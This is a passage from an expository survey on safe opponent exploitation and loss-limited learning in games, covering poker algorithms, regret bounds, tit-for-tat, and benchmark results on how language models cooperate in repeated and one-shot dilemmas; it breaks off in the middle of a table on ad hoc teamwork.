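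Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms differ in how they use gifts. One risks up to the whole balance each round, while another plays a full best response only once the balance covers that response's exploitability. All of them need an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for a large poker game. Jeary and Turrini adapt them to approximate strategies by replacing the security level with the worst-case payoff of the strategy the agent already has. In the running example, an agent that plays row 1 45 per cent of the time has a worst case of 0.1 and earns 0.35 against column 1. Because it guarantees itself less than an exact maximin agent would, it can count the difference of 0.25 as a gift to risk on exploitation, while the exact agent would have received none.

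### Pinning the opponent to a model

Michael Johanson and colleagues proposed another compromise in 2007, the restricted Nash response. It is the agent's side of an equilibrium in a modified game, in which the opponent has to follow the model with probability *w* and can otherwise play as it likes. At *w* = 0 the agent plays an equilibrium strategy of the original game, and at *w* = 1 it plays a best response to the model. In a zero-sum game, free play means hostile play, so the agent chooses *s* to maximise

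*w* × *u*(*s*, model) + (1 − *w*) × min over *t* of *u*(*s*, *t*).

For any *w* between 0 and 1, a strategy that earns more against the model must have a lower worst case, because otherwise its total would be higher. But the designer chooses *w* rather than the loss, and finds out only afterwards how exploitable the strategy is.

In the running example, a free opponent can cancel the model's bias by playing column 2 often enough to bring the overall probability of column 1 down to 0.4. This is possible as long as 0.7*w* is at most 0.4, so the restricted response jumps from maximin to row 1 at *w* = 4/7, the same threshold as before.

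Larger games have many strategies between equilibrium and a full best response, and the first steps away from equilibrium can add little risk. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* gives an example from Leduc hold'em with an opponent that calls far too often. A restricted response with *w* = 0.5 earned 46 per cent of the gain from a full best response and was only 6 per cent as exploitable. In the running example, an agent must take 46 per cent of the risk to get 46 per cent of the gain. However, the poker figures assume that the agent has an exact model of the opponent, and an opponent that deviated only mildly from equilibrium offered almost no gain at low exploitability.

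Johanson and Bowling's data-biased response (2009) applies the restriction separately at each decision instead of once for the whole hand, so the weight *w* can vary between decisions. An agent can rely on its model in situations it has seen often and assume the opponent can choose freely in those it has rarely seen.

### Adapting during a hand

An agent has to recompute a restricted response for the whole game whenever its model changes, which is slow in a large game. Strong poker programs usually start from a blueprint, a strategy computed in advance for the whole game, and refine only the subgame, the part that can still follow from the current situation. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, build exploitation into this refinement. Their method, Safe Exploitation Search, estimates how likely the opponent is to hold each possible hand when the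 subgame begins. It then looks for the strategy that maximises

α × (average improvement on the blueprint, weighted by the estimate) + (1 − α) × (smallest improvement against any hand).

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent relies on the estimate. Both terms assume the opponent plays perfectly from then on, so the method exploits only what the opponent's earlier actions reveal about its hand.

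Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on exploitability. Let τ be the largest relative difference between the estimated probability of a hand and its probability under equilibrium play. Let Δ be the largest error in the blueprint's values at the start of a subgame, compared with the best strategy that changes only the subgames. If (2τ + 1)α is below 1, the agent's exploitability exceeds that best strategy's by at most

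2Δ / (1 − (2τ + 1)α).

With τ = 0.5 and α = 0.3, the bound is 5Δ, compared with 2Δ for an agent that ignores the estimate. At the same α, the bound no longer applies once τ exceeds about 1.17. Because τ compares the estimate with equilibrium play, the bound can fail to apply even when the estimate is perfectly accurate, if the opponent plays far enough from equilibrium. Such opponents are often the ones most worth exploiting.

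Predicting the opponent's later actions as well is much riskier. Liu and colleagues tested a version of their Safe Exploitation Search that did this, with a small error in the model. When both methods relied fully on their estimates, this version was about 18 times as exploitable as the original and lost to an opponent that the original beat.

*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues against Safe Exploitation Search because it may leave an agent more exploitable than its blueprint. The paper proposes a standard called adaptation safety, which requires that adapting to an opponent never raise exploitability above the blueprint's. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent has a blueprint that plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Against an opponent that always plays scissors, it loses an average of 1/4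 per round. Switching to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 wins an average of 1/4 per round, and the worst case is still an average loss of 1/4. Adaptation safety therefore protects an agent only as well as its blueprint does, and an agent whose blueprint was the exact equilibrium of this game could not adapt at all.

Ge and colleagues' method, OX-Search, also maximises the average improvement, but considers only strategies that do at least as well as the blueprint against every hand the opponent might hold. An opponent therefore gains nothing by misleading the agent about its hand. Ge and colleagues prove that an exact solution satisfies adaptation safety. A practical version replaces the condition with a penalty. This change can raise exploitability by at most the range of payoffs divided by the size of the penalty. In Leduc and the larger game Flop Hold'em, OX-Search remained less exploitable than its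 blueprint even when its estimates were poor. For games too large to search to the end, Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2024) combine an opponent model with search that looks only a limited distance ahead.

*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) compared these methods on Leduc, starting each from the same approximate equilibrium strategy. The table shows changes in average payoff relative to that strategy.

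| Method | Against weak opponents | Against the worst opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting strategy | 0 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Naive best response | +0.110 | −0.185 | 0.156 |
| Restricted Nash response | +0.041 | −0.042 | 0.058 |
| Data-biased response | +0.049 | −0.054 | 0.064 |
| Safe Exploitation Search | +0.056 | −0.035 | 0.047 |
| OX-Search | +0.059 | −0.030 | 0.041 |
| StratFormer | +0.066 | −0.045 | 0.052 |
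| SafeAdapt-Poker | +0.072 | −0.013 | 0.026 |

The two search methods earned about half as much as the naive best response against weak opponents, but lost less than a fifth as much against the worst-case opponent. OX-Search was still more exploitable than the starting strategy, which adaptation safety should rule out. This may be because the search only approximated the solution that the theorem assumes. In the same comparison, StratFormer was about three times as exploitable as the starting strategy.

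SafeAdapt-Poker limits how far the agent's play departs from the starting strategy over a whole session. It measures each departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and deducts it from a budget *B*. If the session's payoff lies between −*U* and *U*, the agent's expected payoff against any opponent stays within *U*√(2*B*) of the starting strategy's. This bound can greatly overstate the possible loss. For one round of the running example, with *U* = 2, a budget that limits the expected loss to 0.4 lets the agent play row 1 only about half the time, while SAFE(0.4) allows 60 per cent.

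An agent with one budget for the whole session must also decide when to use it. Hu and colleagues ran a test in which small opportunities came early and large ones late. An agent that considered only the current decision had enough budget left for 63 per cent of the large opportunities. One that also estimated the future value of its budget had enough for 78 per cent.

### Checking a strategy before playing it

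CS-RNR, Boning Li and Longbo Huang's method in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, starts with equilibrium play and counts the opponent's actions. In Leduc, it sorts these actions into 12 situations by betting round, the opponent's likely hand, and whether the opponent faces a raise.

For each action in each situation, the agent computes a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with high probability, all contain the true frequency. An ordinary 95 per cent interval is meant for a single look at the data, so checking one after every hand would raise the chance of a false alarm far above 5 per cent. CS-RNR flags an action only if its whole interval is more than 0.1 from the equilibrium frequency. Against a fixed opponent, the chance of any false alarm during the match is at most 5 per cent, if the grouping of situations introduces no large errors.

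The agent then builds a model of the opponent that departs from equilibrium only for flagged actions, and only by the smallest amount the interval allows. If an equilibrium opponent would raise 20 per cent of the time and the interval runs from 45 to 65 per cent, the model adds 25 percentage points to the raising frequency. At set points in the match, the agent computes data-biased responses to this model, trying values of *w* from 0 to 0.9 and moving up at most two steps at a time.

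Before playing a candidate strategy, the agent searches the entire game tree for the opponent's best reply and calculates how much that reply would cost the agent. This amount is the strategy's certificate. If it is within the agent's budget, which was 0.15 chips per hand in the main experiment, the agent plays the strategy exactly as computed. Otherwise it discards the strategy and stays at a lower *w*. In Leduc, the check takes about 3 milliseconds, while computing the agent's response takes 6.6 seconds.

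The certificate assumes the opponent's best reply, so it holds against every opponent, including one that knows the agent's strategy. A bad model of the opponent can reduce the agent's gains, but it can't push the expected loss above the limit by more than a small numerical error in the value of the game. The method in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* is safe only with high probability, because it relies on a set of strategies that probably includes the opponent's.

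Li and Huang tested CS-RNR for 800 hands against each of 24 scripted Leduc opponents. Half made one or two glaring mistakes, and the other half deviated slightly everywhere. The table shows average gains in chips per hand over equilibrium play during the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
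| Binary gate | 0.034 | No certificate |
| Best response to the model in half of all hands | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Data-biased response, *w* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The binary gate plays the equilibrium strategy, tests a possible exploit in a tenth of hands, and switches to a full best response only once its winnings confirm the exploit. CS-RNR gained 6.2 times as much as the binary gate, but this was 18 per cent of what perfect knowledge of the opponent would have earned. Playing a best response to the same model in half of all hands earned slightly more than CS-RNR but was 13.6 times as exploitable as the budget allows. A data-biased response with *w* fixed at 0.5 did almost as well as CS-RNR and happened to stay within the budget. In a smaller test, fixing *w* at 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65 per cent. The certificate therefore contributes more to safety than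 to gain.

Li and Huang also audited 36,000 hands against adaptive opponents in Leduc, Liar's Dice and a larger version of Leduc. No loss exceeded its certificate by more than the numerical tolerance of 0.005 chips. The theorem already implies this result, so the audit mainly tests the software. In Leduc, CS-RNR lost 0.009 chips per hand to a deceptive opponent that displayed a false weakness and then played a best response. Without a budget, the same system lost 1.25 chips per hand to that opponent.

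The main weakness of CS-RNR is that it takes a long time to confirm a deviation. If an opponent takes some action 28 per cent of the time instead of 10, the agent needs about a thousand observations to confirm it, and 800 hands of Leduc provide only 40 to 155 per situation. In a separate test on the 12 opponents that deviated slightly, CS-RNR began to exploit one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. In the larger, ten-card version of Leduc, the numbers were zero, one and four. Three other opponents in that game made mistakes worth at least 1.3 chips per hand to a perfect best response, but CS-RNR gained nothing from them in 800 hands because the situations where they made those mistakes were too rare. The exact certificate is also feasible only in games small enough for the agent to examine the whole tree.

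### Hands the opponent never shows

More observations do not help if they leave out the relevant facts. Jeary and Turrini's main algorithm assumes that the agent sees the opponent's cards after every hand, but a poker player who folds usually keeps their cards hidden. Suppose the opponent can respond to a bet by folding or by calling and showing its cards. The agent then sees the opponent's cards only when the opponent calls. Guo (2026) points out in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* that an agent that learns only from these hands will conclude that the opponent never folds, and more data will make it more certain. The number of folds is public, but it does not show which hands the opponent folds.

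In Guo's method, the agent deliberately takes some hands to a showdown, using only strategies that stay within its loss limit. It can then work out by subtraction how many strong and weak hands the opponent folded. Suppose the opponent faces 1,000 bets, half of them with a strong hand, and the agent sees it call with 450 strong hands and 150 weak ones. The opponent must have folded about 50 strong hands and 350 weak ones.

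A tighter loss limit can slow this learning. Guo defines safe observation capacity as the most the agent can do, within its limit, to bring about the decision it wants to observe. Under Guo's assumptions, the number of hands needed for a given accuracy is inversely proportional to this capacity. If neither the blueprint nor any other strategy with the same guarantee ever reaches the decision, halving a small loss limit doubles the number of hands.

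Guo tested the method on simplified endgames of hold'em with an ante of 1 chip and a loss limit of 0.5 chips per hand. One opponent folded too often in the last betting round. After a million hands, an agent that used only public information could guarantee a gain of 0.485 chips per hand against any opponent consistent with its data, and it actually gained 0.688. With deliberate showdowns, the guarantee rose to 0.692 and the actual gain to 0.810, close to the maximum of 0.828 possible within the limit. In a separate test, Guo constructed an opponent that took each public action exactly as often as an equilibrium player would. Deliberate showdowns exposed it within 3,000 hands in all 100 runs, with no false alarms in 100 runs against an equilibrium opponent. The guaranteed gains depend on the opponent keeping the same strategy while the agent collects data, but the loss limit holds even if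 the opponent changes its strategy.

### Loss limits outside zero-sum games

A loss limit is also useful with a potential partner, but the calculation changes because the partner can respond in its own interest. *Cooperation in Games* (Damer, 2019) combines ε-safety and the restricted Nash response for general-sum games. The agent assumes that its counterpart will play as predicted with probability *w* and otherwise play its own best response to the agent's strategy. The agent then maximises its expected payoff while keeping its worst-case payoff no more than *r* below its security level.

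In the stag hunt, an agent that hunts stag with probability *x* risks 3*x*. A partner that knows *x* will join in only if *x* is at least 3/4, so the agent has to risk 2.25 to get it to join. With a smaller limit, hunting stag makes sense only if the agent has good reason to predict that its partner will do so anyway. But if catching a stag together were worth 100 to each hunter, the partner would join in once *x* reached 3 per cent. The agent could raise its average payoff from 3 to 5.91 by risking only 0.09.

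## Repeated play: learning with a guaranteed minimum

An agent that meets the same counterpart many times can try to cooperate, see how the counterpart responds, and go back to its maximin strategy if the attempt fails. In a long match, a few bad rounds at the start hardly change the average. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, turned this idea into three requirements for an agent that knows the payoffs but not its opponent's strategy:

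- Against any opponent in a target class, which the designer picks in advance, the agent averages at least what a best response would earn.
- Against every other opponent, it averages at least its security level.
- Against a copy of itself, it averages at least its lowest payoff in any Nash equilibrium, leaving out equilibria that another equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other.

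The agent may miss each figure by a small margin ε and may fail with a small probability δ, but the number of rounds it needs must grow at most polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

The designer has to pick a target class because no agent can learn the best response to every opponent. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2006) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One opponent cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects forever. Another cooperates until the agent first cooperates, then defects forever. Either first move makes one of these opponents defect forever, and the agent cannot know beforehand which one it faces.

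### An algorithm that checks its own average

Powers and Shoham wrote an algorithm for the simplest target class, opponents that play the same mixed strategy in every round. Its steps are easiest to follow in Chicken, where each player gets 0 if both dare and 2 if both yield. If only one dares, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1.

1. The agent starts with a bully strategy, the one that earns it most if the opponent learns to play a best response to it. In Chicken it dares, which pays 4 once the opponent yields.
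2. After a set number of rounds, it starts to check whether bullying pays. If not, it switches in each round, with a fixed probability, to a near-best response to the opponent's past play. Two copies of the agent both begin by daring and get 0, and the random switching lets one of them yield before the other.
3. The agent then chooses a strategy for the rest of the match. If the opponent's action frequencies have barely changed since the opening rounds, it plays a best response to them. Otherwise it goes on bullying if that has worked, and if not, it plays a best response to the opponent's recent actions.
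4. From then on, it checks its average payoff at regular intervals. If the average is clearly below its security level, it plays maximin until the next check. If not, it plays the strategy it chose.

The regular check provides the safety guarantee because a wrong guess about the opponent can hurt the agent for only one block of rounds before it switches to maximin, and one block matters less as the match goes on. Powers and Shoham prove that the algorithm meets all three requirements after a number of rounds proportional to (*b*/ε)³/δ, where *b* is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. Making the margin ε ten times smaller therefore takes a thousand times as many rounds.

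They tested the algorithm on GAMUT, a large collection of games, in matches of 200,000 rounds against six other learning algorithms, four fixed strategies and itself. It earned the highest average against every opponent except itself. The bully strategy earned more against the algorithm than the algorithm earned against its own copy, because the algorithm always gives way to a bully. When each method played a copy of itself, the algorithm came a close second. These averages cover only the last 20,000 rounds, so they leave out what the algorithm lost while it was learning.

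The safety requirement makes an agent give way to bullies. Powers and colleagues point out that in Chicken, an agent that has to average its security level of 1 against every opponent must yield to one that always dares. An opponent that knows about the guarantee can therefore dare every time and collect 4.

### Opponents that remember

The self-play requirement was weak. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a one-round prisoner's dilemma, so two copies could meet the requirement by defecting forever. Powers and colleagues replaced it with a stricter requirement that copies reach an outcome where neither can do better without hurting the other. In their new algorithm, PCM(S), agents identify one another by playing one action for a block of rounds and a different action for the next block, a pattern that an opponent with a fixed mixed strategy is very unlikely to produce by chance.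 They then coordinate on a good joint plan, and an agent left without cooperative partners plays maximin.

The next table shows the average payoff when all players use the same method, in games with payoffs from −1 to 1.

| Method | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCM(S) | 0.496 | 0.675 | 0.559 |
| Local Q-learning | 0.400 | 0.550 | 0.340 |
| GIGA-WoLF | 0.374 | 0.411 | 0.255 |
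| Maximin | 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.023 |

PCM(S) has an advantage here because its copies share a signal, which it can't rely on with a stranger's program. But Q-learning and GIGA-WoLF use no such signal and still earned more than three times as much as maximin.

A second version, PCM(A), targets opponents whose choices depend on the last *k* rounds. The agent counts what the opponent does after each possible history of that length. With two actions per player there are 4 histories of one round, 64 of three rounds and 1,024 of five, so learning slows sharply as *k* grows. A third version, for two players, first tries to teach the opponent to play for an outcome that gives the opponent more than its security level. If the opponent departs from that outcome, the agent punishes it by holding it to its security level. This version also returns to maximin if the agent's average payoff drops too low.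 With a memory of one round, it did better than the other methods in nearly every two-player game tested.

In *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*, Chakraborty and Stone let the agent also estimate the length of the opponent's memory. Their agent keeps a model for every length up to a maximum and chooses the shortest one that longer models do not improve on. In one of their examples, the opponent picks an action with probability 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 or 0.7, depending on which of four outcomes the previous round had. A model without memory must be wrong by at least 0.25 after at least one of these outcomes. If the agent accepts a 1 per cent error rate for each comparison between models, their formula requires about 770 observations of each outcome, or more than 3,000 rounds.

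In the published version of this algorithm, the agent could mistake an arbitrary opponent for one with a short memory, settle on a response to that model, and average less than its security level. Chakraborty and Stone corrected this by having the agent periodically check its average payoff and then play enough rounds of maximin to bring it back up.

All these agents know the payoffs and see what the counterpart does. Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, study agents that see only their own payoffs. Such an agent keeps an aspiration level, a payoff that it considers good enough. If the last round paid at least that much, it repeats its action. Otherwise it picks an action at random. It then moves its aspiration *α* towards the payoff *r* it has just received:

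new *α* = *λα* + (1 − *λ*)*r*, with *λ* between 0 and 1.

In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, two agents with high aspirations are dissatisfied with mutual defection and keep trying other actions. Once both aspirations have fallen to 3 or below, the first round of mutual cooperation satisfies both agents, and they repeat it forever. But an agent with low aspirations may settle for too little. Crandall and Goodrich's improved version, SALT, occasionally changes its aspirations, which makes it secure in every game and, in most games, efficient against copies of itself.

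However, SALT guarantees only what an agent can secure with a single action, which is −1 instead of 0.2 in the running example. Crandall and Goodrich note that some learning methods approach the full security level with just as little information but seem to lose the ability to cooperate efficiently.

### Low regret implies near-security

An agent with low learning regret earns almost as much as its best single action would have earned against the same play. Such an agent is also nearly safe, and the proof takes a few lines. Let *q* be the frequencies with which the counterpart played its actions over *T* rounds, and let *s*\* be the agent's maximin strategy. Against *q*, the best single action earns at least as much as any mixture, including *s*\*, and *s*\* earns at least the security level *v* against anything:

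max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *q*) ≥ *u*(*s*\*, *q*) ≥ *v*.

If the agent's total regret is *R*, its average payoff is the left-hand side minus *R*/*T*, which is at least *v* − *R*/*T*. As the regret per round approaches zero, this guarantee approaches the agent's security level.

Exponential weights is a standard method for keeping regret low. In each round, the agent plays each action with a probability proportional to e^(*ηG*), where *G* is the total the action would have earned so far. With *N* actions, payoffs from 0 to 1 and *η* = √(8 ln *N* / *T*), the expected regret per round is at most √(ln *N* / 2*T*). Payoffs in the running example range from −1 to 2, so its bound is three times as large.

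| Rounds | Largest shortfall, two actions, payoffs 0 to 1 | Guaranteed average in the running example | Guaranteed average if the opponent always plays column 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | −0.36 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 1.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.18 | 1.98 |

One-shot maximin guarantees an expected 0.2 from the first round, but the low-regret agent only approaches that guarantee after thousands of rounds. Against an opponent that always plays column 1, however, the low-regret agent earns nearly 2 per round, while the maximin agent still earns 0.2.

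Exponential weights also works against the opponent that held a counting agent to −1 in every round by always countering its next move. The agent now randomises, so the opponent cannot predict its action, and its expected average payoff over 1,000 rounds is at least 0.14. McCracken and Bowling's Safe Policy Selection has a tighter limit over the same number of rounds, but it needs a good model to gain much from a weak opponent.

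### Why a low-regret agent may refuse to cooperate

Low regret is less useful when the counterpart reacts to what the agent does. Consider a repeated prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, the agent's first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the counterpart plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous action. An agent that always cooperates gets 3 per round. Against the same sequence of counterpart actions, it would have gotten 5 per round by defecting, so its regret is 2 per round. An agent that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, and its regret is zero.

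Against any counterpart, each round in which the agent cooperates adds at least 1 to its regret, because defecting yields 2 more if the counterpart cooperates and 1 more if it defects. An agent whose regret per round approaches zero must therefore cooperate in a share of rounds that also approaches zero. Against tit-for-tat, its average payoff approaches 1.

Regret is calculated as if the counterpart would have acted the same way whatever the agent did, but a tit-for-tat player would have stopped cooperating with an agent that defected. Powers and colleagues trace this assumption to the idea's origins in games with large populations, where one player's choice hardly affects what others do later. A stronger definition could compare the agent with strategies that respond to past play, including ones that cooperate with those who cooperate. Researchers have begun to develop such definitions,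 but an agent then needs time to test each strategy, and some counterparts will punish it permanently for a test.

### Tit-for-tat is almost as safe as defection

In this game, constant defection is the maximin strategy and guarantees 1 point per round, or *n* points over *n* rounds. Tit-for-tat never ends more than one point below that total, whatever the counterpart does.

Tit-for-tat gets 0 only when it cooperates and the counterpart defects. It then defects until the counterpart cooperates again, and it gets 5 in that round. So there is a round worth 5 between any two rounds worth 0, and every other round is worth at least 1. Compared with getting 1 every round, each 0 loses one point and each 5 gains four, so tit-for-tat's total can fall short by at most one point.

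The table shows totals over 100 rounds.

| Counterpart | Tit-for-tat | Constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 99 | 100 |
| Tit-for-tat | 300 | 104 |
| Cooperates until the first defection, then always defects | 300 | 104 |
| Alternates, cooperating first | 248 | 300 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | 500 |

So an agent can risk one point to gain almost 200 if its counterpart reciprocates, but it gives up the chance to exploit counterparts that cooperate no matter what it does. The risk also depends on the payoffs. If a betrayed player lost 100 points instead of 1, tit-for-tat could lose 100 points in the first round, and a longer match would help only if the counterpart cooperated again.

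Noise weakens both the cooperation and the guarantee. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes how one accidental defection can set off a spiral of retaliation between two tit-for-tat players. The players then take turns defecting, with the defector getting 5 and the other getting 0, and their average falls from 3 to 2.5. Further mistakes can lead them into mutual defection or back to cooperation. In a long match with random errors, they spend a quarter of their time in each cell of the payoff table and average 2.25, however rare the errors are.

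*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, a 2025 study of strategies written by language models, includes 1,000-round matches in which each action has a 10 per cent chance of flipping. With this much noise, a player that always tries to defect averages 1.29 points per round against an opponent that does the same. Tit-for-tat averages only 1.20 against that opponent, because it responds to accidental cooperation by cooperating. Its shortfall over the match is about 88 points, compared with one point without noise.

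Generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection 10 per cent of the time, which ends cycles of retaliation. But without noise it averages 0.9 against a constant defector, so its shortfall grows by an average of 0.1 points per round. Software can also introduce noise. In the experiments in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), the program records a defection if it cannot read a language model's answer after one retry, so a formatting error could provoke retaliation from tit-for-tat.

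### Language models in repeated dilemmas

Payne and Alloui-Cros entered language models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments with the payoffs above. Their main opponents were ten fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat and a Bayesian player that estimates which of four types it faces and plays a best response. Each tournament had five phases and began with two copies of every player. Between phases, copies of players with higher scores per move replaced copies of lower-scoring players, so the total stayed at 24. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated and how many copies of each remained in the fifth phase.

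| Chance of ending after each round | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Bayesian player | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.6%, 3 copies | 85.2%, 2 copies | 7 copies | 2 copies |
| 25% | 87.1%, 2 copies | 76.8%, 2 copies | 2 copies | 2 copies |
| 75% | 95.7%, 0 copies | 2.2%, 16 copies | 0 copies | 0 copies |

The player that modelled its opponents spread the most when matches were long, but defection won when they were short, as expected from the payoffs. If a match has a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, constant defection earns an expected 5.3 against tit-for-tat, while cooperation earns 4. With a 10 per cent chance of ending, cooperation earns 30 and defection 14. Gemini adjusted to the shorter matches, but GPT-4o mini cooperated even more than before and disappeared by the third phase.

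Even so, Gemini and GPT-4o mini had similar average scores in the short matches, 2.207 and 2.171 per move. GPT-4o mini's average covers only the two phases it survived, when there were still cooperators to play against. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, so small differences in the number of copies may be due to chance.

In another tournament, with a 10 per cent chance of ending, Claude 3 Haiku joined Gemini, GPT-4o mini, the Bayesian player and a random player. Each started with four copies. The three language models cooperated in 92 to 96 per cent of their moves. The Bayesian player and Gemini finished with six copies each, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three.

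In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired six models with one another in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player can gain by slightly undercutting the other. They told each model to maximise its own points. In the repeated version, each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another, and the models saw the previous three rounds.

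They scaled the scores so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. In all four games, the payoff when everyone defects is also each player's security level, so a model with a negative score would have done better with maximin. The last column shows scores after a simulated selection process in which more successful models became more common.

| Model | Single round | Repeated | Repeated, after selection |
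|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Population average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.99 |

In single rounds, every model except GPT-4o defected almost always. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games, and the others took advantage of it. Repetition brought the average more than halfway from the security level to full cooperation. The differences between models in the repeated column are small compared with their uncertainty, which is at least 0.12.

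Models cooperated much less when their partner changed every round. Those that could see a new partner's recent record scored an average of 0.32, and those that also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners scored 0.23. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) examined how 25 models respond to cooperation and defection, mostly in ten-round games whose length the models knew. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to tit-for-tat, cooperating 92.8 per cent of the time after its counterpart cooperated and 4.5 per cent after a defection. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro were 77.5 and 2.8 per cent. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in either case, while Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2 per cent) than after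 cooperation (14.3 per cent).

The models also differed in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro never did. A tit-for-tat player whose counterpart cooperates for nine rounds and then defects scores 27 points instead of 30, still far above the 10 that constant defection guarantees.

Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. This comparison is not entirely fair, because nine of the strongest models, including Opus, played only fixed strategies, once each, while GPT-5 Nano also played other language models. Affonso compares cooperation rates, not points, so the results do not show which behaviour scored best. They show that an agent should be careful about judging a counterpart by its maker, since cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o mini to 6.3 per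 cent in GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash.

### High-stakes dilemmas without a second round

An agent that plays only once cannot retaliate, so tit-for-tat offers it no protection. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 one-shot scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks. In one scenario, a defence minister chooses between limiting autonomous weapons and deploying them quickly, while a rival state makes the same choice. Each scenario has the structure of one of six simple games. The main test pairs each model with itself and measures how often the two sides reach the outcome with the highest total payoff. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

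| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 92 | 70 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 87 | 84 | 81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 91 | 31 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 91 | 85 | 63 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 87 | 26 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 54 | 20 | 35 |
| Average of 15 models | 47 | 77 | 57 | 61 |

A maximin agent would do very badly on much of this test. It would defect in the prisoner's dilemma and hunt hare in the stag hunt, and these two games make up 53 per cent of the scenarios. In Chicken it would always swerve, which is the cooperative choice.

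A high score does not mean a model protects the party it acts for. In the weapons scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. If they had faced each other, the minister advised by Claude would have gotten the worst outcome. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the average score fell by 6 points, and the most cooperative models took most of the loss.

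The description of the game also affects the choice. When the models saw only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, without the story, they chose defection, the equilibrium action, 91 per cent of the time on average. A designer who tests an agent on bare payoff tables may therefore overestimate how often it defects in realistic situations.

Cobben and colleagues also tested ways to improve outcomes for six of the models. A trusted mediator that privately recommends an action to each side worked best, raising the average score from 62 to about 93 per cent. Messages and contracts helped less and backfired in Chicken. Models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve, and the share of crashes rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts.

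## Cooperating with unfamiliar partners

In the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, a cautious agent can guarantee itself a minimum payoff by hunting hare or defecting, whatever its partner does. Many joint tasks have no such fallback. If one cook can reach only the ingredients and the other only the stove, neither can make soup alone, so each has a security level of zero.

Researchers call work with unknown partners on such tasks ad hoc teamwork. According to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Michael Bowling and Peter McCracken, who also devised Safe Policy Selection, introduced the problem in 2005, and Peter Stone and colleagues formally defined it in 2010. The goal is an agent that collaborates efficiently and robustly with teammates it has never met, on tasks that every team member can contribute to. The agent can't control its teammates and has agreed on nothing with them beforehand,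 but they share at least part of its objective. Stone and colleagues also assumed that the teammates are competent, although the agent doesn't know how they will behave.

### Why the worst teammate is a poor guide

*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which two agents each fetch one of two objects at the same time and succeed only if they choose different ones. Suppose they play ten rounds and earn 1 point for each success. One possible teammate always takes the first object, another always takes the second, and a third is a saboteur who ruins every round. The table shows the agent's expected total under three policies and each policy's largest regret, measured against the best possible total with the same teammate.

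| Agent's policy | Teammate takes first | Teammate takes second | Saboteur | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
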